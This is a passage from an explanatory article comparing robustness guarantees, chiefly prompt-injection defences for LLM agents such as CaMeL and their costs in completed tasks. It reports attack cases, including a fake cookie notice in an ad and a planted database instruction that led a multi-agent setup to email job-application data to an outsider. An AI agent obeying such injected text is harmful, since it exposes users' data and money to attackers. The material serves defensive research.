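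The theorem assumes that the correct label for each input never changes and that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. If the best classifier of that type is wrong on 2% of cases, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 5%. Rejectron also can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it may reject more people from groups that are rare in the training data.

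### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Engineers can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. If a bank lets each account send at most €1,000 a day to new payees, a fraudster who fools its model every time can still take only €1,000 a day from each account this way. The limit doesn't depend on the model, so he can't get around it by studying the model. But it also prevents honest customers from paying a new builder €5,000 in one day.

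*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a similar rule for language-model agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each action.

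Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program. The model that writes the program never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker's wording can't change what the model writes.

This reduces what the agent can do. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two other defences on AgentDojo.

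| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

This comparison comes from SecureClaw's own evaluation, which required adapting the other two systems, so it may not show CaMeL at its best. AgentDojo also uses a fixed set of attacks, so CaMeL's score of zero would be weak evidence of security if its design didn't explain why the attacks fail.

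More capable models lose less performance under CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it with five models on multi-step professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A different design may also reduce the loss. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and hide from the planning model only the data that would restrict its later actions. With suitable rules, this stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the rules switched off, the design still reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

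The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planning model has to prepare for everything that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested a version of CaMeL on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do. The protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts.

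An attacker can still misuse steps that the program does contain. Plans for browsing the web usually include closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Security rules can block some attacks of this kind, but they further reduce what the agent can do. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category got past CaMeL with its rules off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

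Some requests leave no clear line between data and instructions. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who edits the file chooses who gets paid. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently designed systems all had trouble with cases like this. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) argues that limits on which tools an agent can use hold however capable the model becomes, but can't determine whether a permitted payment is the right one.

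The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent had it summarized, both without obeying the instruction. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email to the outsider. Passing outside data through a separate channel fixed the problem but reduced the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

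### Comparing the costs

| Guarantee | What engineers give up | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Accuracy and computing time | 57% accuracy with no attack, to certify 37% at a radius of 1 |
| Distributionally robust optimization | Accuracy in ordinary conditions | 3.5 points |
| Low regret | A label in every round | 10,000 labels to stay within 107 mistakes of the best filter |
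| Adaptive conformal inference | A label for every case | 10,000 labels to keep misses between 8.2% and 11.8% |
| Abstention | Answers | Up to 6.5% of ordinary cases rejected |
| System design | Function | 13 to 22 points fewer tasks completed |

Rejectron wouldn't work for a bank that handles 100,000 payments a day and can check only 100 of them, because it might reject 6,500 ordinary payments. The bank also gets its labels too late for the two methods that need one after every case. A spending limit would suit it better. An email service can put doubtful messages in a separate folder. Its users label some of their mail every day, but the regret limit requires a label for every message.

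Low regret and adaptive conformal inference both allow some failures, and an opponent can save those failures for the most valuable target, so they are a poor fit for an agent that guards a company's secrets. Restricting the agent's actions can block even the first attempt, provided that the rules cover the action the opponent needs the agent to take.
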